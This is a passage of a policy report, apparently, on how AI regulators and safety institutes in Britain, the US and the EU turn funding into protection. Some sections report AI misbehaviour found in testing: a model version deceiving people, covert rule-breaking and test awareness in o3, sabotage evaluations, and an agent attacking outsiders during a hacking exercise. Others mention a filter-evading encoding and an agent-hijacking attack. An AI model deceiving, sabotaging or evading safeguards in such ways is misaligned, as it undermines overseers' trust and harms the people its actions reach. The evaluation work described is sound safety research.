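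Congress could change this. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) described bills that might reshape the federal rules, but also an administration committed to removing regulations and getting more automated vehicles on the road. NHTSA says in its budget request that its rule-making office "will focus on deregulation activities" in 2027. Some of this deregulation is sensible, since a rule written for cars with steering wheels may protect nobody in a car without one. But a donor or legislator who gave that office more money hoping for stricter rules would probably be disappointed.

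### Medical AI, and the chatbots outside it

The FDA can keep many medical devices off the market until its reviewers are satisfied. By mid-2025, its public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading scans and other medical images. Most of the listed devices reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, which is usually less demanding than proving a product's benefits from scratch.

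A company that retrained the software in a medical device used to face the possibility of a new FDA clearance for each significant change, which discouraged improvements. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a company's plan for making and testing future changes when it approves the device. More reviewers would have processed the repeat applications faster, but the new law made many of those applications unnecessary.

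Generative AI, which creates text or images, fits this system less well. A tool that looks for cancer gives one of a few answers, so reviewers can count how often it is wrong. A therapy chatbot can reply in countless ways, and might go wrong only after an hour with an unusually distressed patient. The firm that sells it may also have built it on another company's model, which that company can change without the firm's agreement. The FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI in November 2024 and its use in mental health a year later. At that point the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

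Most people who discuss their mental health with AI use products the FDA does not review. Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the FDA judges this mainly from what the company says about the product. A company that advertises a model as a treatment for depression has to satisfy the FDA. If another company offers the same model as a general assistant and doesn't mention depression, its product will usually fall outside the FDA's rules, even if a million depressed people talk to it every week and it could do far more harm. A 2016 law also excludes some software for general wellbeing from the definition of a device.

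Without the definition, the FDA might have to review every search engine and diary app that people use when they are unhappy. But it rewards companies for avoiding medical claims, however customers use their products. Doubling the number of reviewers would shorten the wait for a company that makes medical claims, but a company that avoids them would still not be reviewed. To cover general chatbots, Congress would probably have to write a test based on how people use a product, or give the job to a different agency.

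### An old power over new models

The Commerce Department, an established agency, has already taken advanced models off the market. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. Congress did not design them for chatbots, but officials found that they could use them to restrict a model itself, regardless of whether it was used in a hospital or a car.

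This is strong evidence that established agencies can act on a model, but weaker evidence that their existing powers are good enough. An export official can restrict who receives a technology on grounds of national security or foreign policy, but that is a poor way to make a developer repair a model that forgets allergies. A company also has less chance to challenge the evidence than a carmaker facing a recall order, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on public consultation and court review.

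The same month, a presidential order set up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release, and expressly did not require a licence. Lawfare's article argued that the two together amount to licensing in practice. Companies that want to avoid another withdrawal have a reason to volunteer. But unlike a medicines company, they can't look up the standard their products have to meet. Only legislation could set a standard that would outlast a change of policy.

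### Europe has the law but needs the staff

The EU, by contrast, wrote the law first. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, with duties starting in stages. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Act divides enforcement. National market surveillance authorities, which already check that products are safe, are generally responsible for high-risk uses of AI. A new AI Office in the European Commission oversees general-purpose models.

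These powers are strong on paper. National authorities can inspect companies without notice, demand the data used to develop a system, see its source code under certain conditions, and order recalls of dangerous systems. The AI Office has similar powers to investigate the models that pose the greatest risks. Developers must also tell it when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for those risks, which gives it earlier warning than a device reviewer normally gets.

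Even so, the Act does not generally require approval before sale. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether their systems count as high-risk, which can be difficult. In one study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Companies must report a serious incident only once they can link it to their system. With AI agents, the cause may lie in a model from one firm, a tool from a second and the settings of a third. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

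Staffing is further behind. In late 2025, the AI Office had 125 staff, some of whom work on promoting AI, against a goal of 140. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit.

Gardhouse and colleagues also compared the AI Office with METR, which employs 30 people to study mainly one kind of risk. That comparison is only suggestive, because METR develops new tests, while a regulator can pay others to run existing ones. Their pay figures are more informative. Base pay for senior technical staff was $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and started at $126,000 at AISI. Technical roles at METR paid $200,000 to $340,000.

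A larger budget would not fix this by itself. The AI Office has to follow the Commission's pay grades and slow hiring procedures, and balance its recruits among member states. It also has no clear plan for getting the computing power to test advanced models, whereas AISI has priority access to national supercomputers. Hiring at least 75 more people at the top of the AI Office's pay band would cost around $15 million a year, with 80% added for running costs. The EU could easily afford that, but it might not find 75 good candidates at that pay.

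### Where money is enough

| Gap | Would money close it? | What else would it take? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA follows up serious crash reports slowly | Yes, if it hires investigators | A budget line reserved for enforcement |
| The EHRC has strong powers over discrimination but cannot look into enough cases | Mostly | Nothing for the cases it already covers |
| The EU AI Office struggles to recruit senior testers | Partly | Exemptions from the Commission's pay and hiring rules |
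| Tesla can launch a robotaxi that only Tesla has certified | No | A law requiring approval before launch |
| Some general chatbots fall outside the rules of Ofcom and the FDA | No | A legal test based on use, or a new duty for another regulator |
| British and American regulators have no general right to inspect an unreleased model for safety | No | A right of access, with penalties for refusal |

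The first two rows are the best value for a government that wants results within a year or so, because the agencies already know what they would do and have the authority to do it. They are also cheap. Restoring the EHRC's budget would cost £9 million a year, less than a tenth of the £120 million that AISI received in October, though the two sums would reduce quite different harms.

The changes in the bottom three rows would cost more than they seem to, because each new power would give an agency more work. If Congress made NHTSA approve robotaxis in advance, its engineers would have to examine every new design, including the many that would have caused no trouble, and a shortage of engineers would delay approvals. An industry levy could help cover the cost, as drug companies' fees do at the FDA. Without the money, an agency under pressure to clear its backlog might hand safety checks back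 to the manufacturers, as the FAA did with Boeing.

Legislators therefore need to pay for some of the staff before a new power takes effect. Europe's delay until December 2027 gives its national authorities time to hire these staff, and Germany's draft law proposed 100 posts for its authority. Britain would find it easier to start having Ofcom cover every chatbot, since Ofcom already employs the AI specialists and mainly needs Parliament to change its remit.

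## Can dedicated AI safety bodies turn more money into protection?

AISI and CAISI cannot order a company to repair a model, so their findings prevent harm only when someone else acts on them. A developer may fix a fault that testers report, ministers may act on a warning, or other organisations may adopt a test or a standard. More money would buy more findings, but how much protection they provide depends on how often others act on them.

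### Faults that developers fixed

The best-documented effects are fixes for security flaws. In 2025 CAISI's staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a person's accounts for them. They first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a trick for taking over the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). AISI's staff sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these also led to fixes.

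Anthropic described a bigger change in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers had found a way to encode harmful conversations so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that encoding.

Apollo Research, an evaluator based in London, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The model deceived people so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to use that version, even inside the company. Anthropic's own staff had seen much the same behaviour, and put most of it down to a known problem that they had not yet fixed. Anthropic released a later version, but its staff would probably have fixed the problem without Apollo's advice.

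Apollo and OpenAI also tested a remedy that year by training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. The number of harms prevented is smaller. Suppose testers report 30 flaws in a year and developers fix 24 of them. If the developers' own staff would have found 15 of those within weeks anyway, nine remain. If criminals would have used two of the nine, the year's testing prevented two attacks. The testing could still have been worth the money if one of those attacks would have been very serious. Neither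 AISI nor CAISI publishes the figures needed to do this calculation with real numbers.

### Warnings that reached ministers

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and AISI published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day at Burnham's request. They told him that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times reported. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it.

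Burnham drew on the letter when he appeared before a parliamentary committee that day. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked other countries to agree on four principles, including independent checks on developers. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

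AISI clearly has the Prime Minister's attention, but it is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the letter. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before AISI's directors wrote to him. A probably AI-assisted cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry had forced services offline the previous week. He might well have set up the committee without the letter, and the committee still has to make decisions before it can protect anyone.

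CAISI's warnings have had less visible results. In September 2025 it reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were much easier to hijack or misuse than the American models it compared them with. No major decision can be confidently traced to that report, and several US agencies had banned DeepSeek from their devices months earlier. CAISI also advises agencies privately, so some effects may be secret, but a funder can't credit results that nobody outside government can see.

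### Tests and standards that others adopt

AISI wrote free software called Inspect for running tests on models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. A small evaluator that adopts Inspect doesn't have to spend months building its own system, and others can repeat its tests more easily. Inspect can't make a badly designed test informative, but it may be some of AISI's best value for money, because each new user costs AISI very little.

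METR, the Californian evaluator, helped to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company says in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards and what it will do if it can't provide them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and most leading developers now have something similar. A small non-profit therefore influenced companies with far more money. But a company can change its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic cited competitive pressure when it dropped its categorical promise not to train models above certain levels of ability without proven safeguards (Wallsten 2026, *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*).

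The tests can also miss dangers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI checks whether a model will sabotage safety research. Staff make the model a research assistant in a simulated AI company and watch what it does. They also asked models to distinguish records of real use from records that AISI's test software had produced on ordinary tasks. The models did little better than guessing, but Souly and colleagues warned that models' awareness of being tested complicated the results. A model might also sabotage research only when it was confident of escaping notice, and AISI's staff tested for no other kind of harm. Three months later, in the incident that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated, an agent attacked real outsiders during a hacking exercise. The sabotage tests were not designed to predict such an attack.

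### Access that companies and presidents can withdraw

AISI lost some of its early access to models in September 2026. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A US official defended the request "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Reports soon afterwards indicated that AISI would not get to test them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

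The White House then reversed its position, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could share models with AISI again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the first press report of the request and the Telegraph's story. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before that first report.

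More money would not have solved this for AISI, because the decision was up to Washington. AISI's testers could examine the models once the public had them, but by then criminals could use them too. Extra testing of open-weight models, by contrast, would not need anyone's consent.

Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that AISI also has no duty to report when a company refuses access. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether its staff found no problem, found one and kept it private, or never saw the model. Requiring AISI to publish a list of the models it tested before release would cost almost nothing. It might annoy some companies, which is a risk because AISI depends on their consent.

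Access to a model also does not guarantee that its problems will be fixed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November, in its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry, that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to see models, require incident reports and stop a release. More money for AISI would help with one of these, the gap in independent checks on companies' safety claims, but most of the others need legislation.

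Even a British law would have limits, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make access a condition of offering a model in Britain. If the White House then repeated its September request, a company would have to disobey one government or stay out of the British market for a while. A small country that insisted on access might get new models later.

### Cheap tests can mislead

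Good tests are becoming more expensive. In July 2026 AISI advised anyone reading an estimate of a model's hacking ability to consider how much computing power the testers had used. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that cheaper tests can make a model look less capable than it is and so distort decisions about whether to release it. AISI noted that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

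Suppose an AI agent tries to break into 20 practice networks. It gets into two when the testers limit each attempt to $10 of computing, and eleven when they raise the limit to $1,000. A regulator who sees only the first result might conclude that the agent is fairly harmless, although a criminal gang could easily afford $1,000 per attempt.

With ten attempts at each network, the cheap test costs $2,000 and the thorough one $200,000. Testing ten models a year thoroughly would cost $2 million for hacking tests alone, while the "limited" CAISI in IFP's estimate would have about $1.8 million a year for all its computing. This is one area where more money directly buys better information, and a small increase in a budget of that size could matter a great deal.

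AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which helps with research and open-weight models. But closed models usually run on their developers' computers, so testers have to pay the developer or accept free access, as METR did at OpenAI. An evaluator that relies on free access can run a thorough test only if the company it is testing provides enough of it. A grant that covered computing would remove that problem, and would probably do more for an evaluator's independence than the same money spent on salaries.

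### What grants for alignment research buy

Testing can reveal that a model misbehaves, but researchers still have to work out how to train one that doesn't. AISI set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund this research, starting with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The fund offered grants of up to £1 million, along with up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

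More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. In February 2026 they announced 60 grants, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. New backers had by then raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, enough to pay two or three researchers for a couple of years.

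Some of the projects are far from the usual work of an AI company:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI agents under control, including what happens when developers decide what an agent remembers and forgets.
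- Physicists at Stanford are testing a way of training models whose outcome is easier to predict.

It is too early to say whether any of this will make AI safer. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), an early paper funded by the project and Coefficient Giving, examines a method of shaping a model's behaviour partway through training. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had also published on this topic that year. Outside scrutiny of a method that companies might rely on is a good use of public money. But there is no documented case yet of a developer changing how it trains a model because of one of the 60 grants.

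This kind of research may attract too little money because its benefits spread beyond whoever pays for it. Suppose a study costs £1 million and would save each of five developers £300,000 by preventing accidents. Together they would save £1.5 million, but a developer that paid for the study alone would lose £700,000, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The people an accident would hurt may not be customers of any of these developers. Economists call research that everyone can use a public good, and governments fund a lot of basic science for the same reason.

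The argument is weaker for research that also helps to sell a product. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the project began, did early work on training models from human feedback. The technique came partly from safety research, but it made chatbots useful enough to be worth billions, so companies soon had good reason to fund it themselves. Grants probably add most where a company would gain little, such as theory, research showing that a popular method doesn't work, or ways for outsiders to check a developer's claims.

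It is uncertain how much good research went unfunded. Irving wrote that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short. His figures suggest that all 100 would have cost around £30 million, so £27 million should have paid for about 90, but it paid for 60. Either the full proposals cost more than he expected or reviewers turned some of them down. If reviewers turned some down, the shortage of money was smaller than it first appeared.

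The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has since granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, with $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs, according to the organisation's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The full grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution argues that AI companies neglect promising approaches, especially theoretical ones. It has an interest in saying so, but its account fits the economics. One of the grant's first effects was to help Resolution recruit Irving, one of AISI's most senior scientists, as a scientific leader.

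OpenAI's contribution could give it influence over researchers, because the grants may pay for research on its own products. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that its money did not affect the selection and only allowed more of the projects that AISI had already vetted to go ahead. That arrangement is sensible, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant may still hesitate to embarrass a donor.

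A second grant has also become less certain. In February, AISI and ministers expected to open another round in the summer, as the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* confirmed. AISI now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Someone who left a secure job for a two-year project might reasonably have counted on that round. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should avoid becoming a research funder because it shouldn't overstretch its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset. The national research councils could take over the administration, while AISI's staff helped to choose the projects.

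### CAISI's difficult year

CAISI got a new director in April 2026, and officials dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has since also served as CAISI's acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes these events.

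The new name followed in the autumn. Two anonymous former officials then told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but outsiders cannot check without published reports.

Supporters of the arrangement reasonably hope that it will give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's budget is small even for an institute, and developers are more likely to take a call seriously if it comes from the White House. Britain offers some support, since AISI's extra money came three months after ministers announced its move to the Cabinet Office, but the July incidents may better explain the money.

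CAISI's private reporting let OpenAI repair the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and publishing them first would have helped attackers. But a hospital choosing between two models, or an FDA reviewer examining a product built on one, can use only what CAISI releases. If Congress approves the larger budget for 2027, it could require CAISI to publish at least a summary of each test within a fixed time, with the dangerous details removed. A permanent director would also help, because researchers with good offers elsewhere are unlikely to join an organisation that has lost two directors in a year.

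### AISI's narrower name and wider role

AISI has been more stable, but ministers have changed its job too. When they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, they told it to concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The driver whose face the software didn't recognise would therefore have to rely on the equality regulator, however much money AISI received. AISI still studies more than its name suggests, including how AI might influence people's views and how society can withstand AI's effects.

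Several critics asked in the autumn whether this was enough. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Rost had already given it his lowest grade, "failing", on the power to correct or stop an AI system. He acknowledges that his ratings are one person's judgements, but few people would disagree with this one. However, ministers set AISI up to inform governments about the risks, and the November letter suggests that it does this well.

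Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry more about relevance. They argue that if AISI can't count on early access, it should depend less on that access. They propose that AISI help British testing firms meet a recognised standard, so that the national accreditation service could certify them, and do more research on how to verify what AI agents have done. This would give AISI useful work that no foreign government could interrupt. It would also make AISI partly responsible for promoting an industry, which could conflict with criticising that industry's standards.

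The letter to Burnham is a small test of AISI's independence. Its directors gave an alarming assessment to the politician who controls their budget, and the public read it the next day. But the Prime Minister chose to publish it, and it supported a policy he wanted to announce. A letter that embarrassed him would be a better test, and the public would be more likely to see one if AISI had a legal right to publish its assessments without a minister's approval.

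### An independent institute or outside auditors

Governments can change an institute's name, leadership or remit at any time, so some people would prefer the work to be done elsewhere. Two proposals from 2026 differ in almost every respect.

| Body | Who pays | Access to unreleased models | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | With the company's consent | Ministers, the White House or the companies |
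| Wallsten's research institute | Donors, through an endowment | None needed | Mainly its own board and scholars |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Probably the companies they audit | Depends on the contract | The companies |

Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposes an institute of about 14 scholars with a budget of $12 million a year. They would study how companies and governments behave, for example whether a developer's safety policy restrains it, and establish the facts after an incident. He argues that government bodies are politically fragile, that universities can close a centre, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and that industry-funded bodies tend towards consensus. His institute would therefore be funded by an endowment that donors could never take back. The endowment would need to be about $300 million if the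 institute spent 4% of it a year.

He compares it to the RAND Corporation, whose researchers helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence over roughly fifteen years. But RAND's history supports him less than he suggests, because the US Air Force paid for most of its early work, gave its researchers secret information and had a direct interest in using their results. An institute with no such client or access would be much freer, but also easier to ignore. It wouldn't find flaws in new models, so it couldn't replace AISI or CAISI. It might help settle what should be done about their results, which neither has the authority to decide. Fifteen years is also a long time to wait when AISI's directors already doubt that oversight will keep up.

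The auditors should be in place much sooner. In September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before those standards are set.

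An auditor under contract could have steadier access than AISI does, perhaps including access to models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face. But a company that dislikes an audit can hire a different auditor the next year. Financial audits have the same weakness, though the law partly makes up for it by requiring listed companies to publish audited accounts and by exposing careless auditors to lawsuits and fines. The administration has not said how it will monitor the Accord. According to ABC News, Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the companies.

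There may also be too few auditors. If each of the six companies needed ten experienced evaluators, they would need 60 people, twice as many as METR employs. Many would have to come from METR, Apollo, AISI and CAISI, which could leave the public bodies with fewer testers. A donor could help by paying a few specialists to compare the audits and publish what each auditor was allowed to see. Five specialists would cost $1.75 million a year at IFP's price.

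## What did the powerful cyber models of 2026 reveal about readiness?

In spring 2026, two new AI models were so good at hacking that governments needed testers to measure the danger and agencies to help banks, hospitals and power companies prepare for it. Britain and the US each had a dedicated AI safety body and an established cyber defence agency, so the episode is a fair test of how well the two kinds of organisation work together.

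Anthropic announced the first model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to more than 40 companies and other organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks.

### The banks

Some American officials were worried before the announcement. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about the security of their models. On 7 April itself, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury. Many were already in Washington for another meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of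 JPMorgan couldn't come, but his bank was among the companies that already had Mythos.

This warning cost almost nothing and went to people who could use it. Large banks have big security teams, and the Federal Reserve's examiners can check later whether a bank has acted. But Bessent and Powell invited only banks whose stability matters to the whole financial system, so a small bank with two IT staff would have had to learn about Mythos from the news.

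State agencies had much less information. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cyber security centre, seems to have relied largely on press reports and Anthropic's statements, and it gave a date for the announcement that was a week too late.

### What the testers found

By 20 April, AISI had published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's staff also told it to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that they thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the task, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

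With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

AISI's staff could test Mythos this quickly because they had been building increasingly hard exercises since 2023. They also track the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year, and the second by almost six. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were then well ahead of even the faster trend. An official who had planned around the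 November estimate would have started preparing, but too slowly.

By early May AISI had also tested GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back may therefore have given defenders only a few weeks' lead.

In Washington, CAISI was testing Mythos's hacking ability by mid-April despite the president's ban on working with Anthropic, according to a Politico report that Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed but could not confirm. On 5 May NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some unreleased ones, and that experts from other agencies could take part through a joint task force. The announcement gave no results for Mythos or GPT-5.5. CAISI's staff may well have briefed other agencies in private,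 but a water company could not have used those briefings.

### CISA in April

CISA, the American cyber defence agency, which is separate from CAISI, should have warned the water company. MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says* reports a congressman's statement at a hearing that CISA had 2,389 staff in March 2026, down from 3,300 in January 2025. This 28% fall is somewhat smaller than the "more than a third" in some press reports.

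Most of the remaining staff were not at work because Congress, in a dispute over immigration enforcement, had not funded CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security. Only about 40% of CISA's employees, some 950 people, could legally keep working without pay. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told the hearing that six members of a threat-hunting and incident response team had resigned in a single day. His staff still dealt with imminent threats but had paused or scaled back security assessments and joint planning with industry, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*.

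The department called its employees back the week after Anthropic's announcement. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026) reported on 16 April that CISA could pay salaries but needed a legal exception for any other spending, and that the shutdown still prevented much of its usual outreach. The administration had just proposed cutting CISA's next budget by about $707 million. GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) noted that the cuts would close the offices through which CISA deals with states and private companies.

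Anthropic had briefed CISA officials on what Mythos could do, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that they too had no access to the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, was already using it. CISA got full access in early June, about nine weeks after the announcement, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The White House had still not set clear rules for using the model.

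The cause of the delay is unclear. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court while negotiating access for civilian agencies, and Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA also contributed.

Earlier access to the model would not have helped CISA much in April. Searching large networks with an advanced model takes a lot of paid computing, which CISA could not easily buy, and its staff could not do much of the outreach needed to share their findings. But a fully staffed CISA without the model would also have started late. It would have spent nine weeks advising companies about a threat its own experts could not examine.

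### Nobody clearly in charge

In the days after the announcement, the White House set up a task force of several agencies, hastily in IFP's view. Congress had already created the Office of the National Cyber Director for this purpose in 2021. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, explains that the office has 85 staff and few powers of its own, so its influence depends on how close its director is to the president. The director, Sean Cairncross, had no technical background in cybersecurity. Bessent reportedly pushed for a presidential order because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly.

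President Trump withdrew a draft of that order in May, hours before he was due to sign it, without telling either man in advance. The version he issued in June made CISA, the Treasury and the NSA jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of new models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that the order did not explain how they would staff this work. The Commerce Department, where CAISI's experienced testers worked, got only a consultative role.

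| Step | Who knew | Who could act | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank meeting, 7 April | The Treasury and the Federal Reserve | The banks and their supervisors | Very little for large banks; a direct warning for small ones |
| AISI's results on Mythos, by 20 April | Anyone who read them | Anyone who ran a network | Authority to make them improve their defences |
| CAISI's tests, by mid-April | CAISI, Anthropic and perhaps other agencies | Agencies with contacts in industry | A result that companies could read |
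| CISA's wait, April to June | CISA, but only from briefings | CISA | Access, staff, and money for anything except salaries |
| Draft order, May | The Treasury and the White House | The president | An official with clear authority |

More money would have directly helped in only one of these rows. CISA badly needed funding, but an extra $10 million for CAISI in April would not have given CISA access to the model or settled who was in charge.

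### The PHP flaws of October

A real emergency followed in the autumn. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on somebody else's server.

PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October, but word had leaked. Security companies had seen the first attempts to exploit the flaws four days earlier, on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

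CISA's staff helped mainly by confirming the danger and setting a deadline. By 27 October, they had confirmed that attackers were successfully exploiting the flaws (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). They gave federal agencies until 29 October to act (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*), eight days after the fixes came out and twelve days after the first known attempts to exploit them.

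That was useful work for an agency still short of people. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance in September. But confirming a threat takes far fewer people than visiting victims and rebuilding their systems. CISA's deadlines also bind only federal agencies, so although many of the world's servers were running outdated versions of PHP, it could not order a private business such as a dental practice to update its website.

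The attacks did less damage than people had feared. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government.

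Some people in the industry have since asked whether they overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't show that they did, because the rush to install the fixes may have kept that number small.

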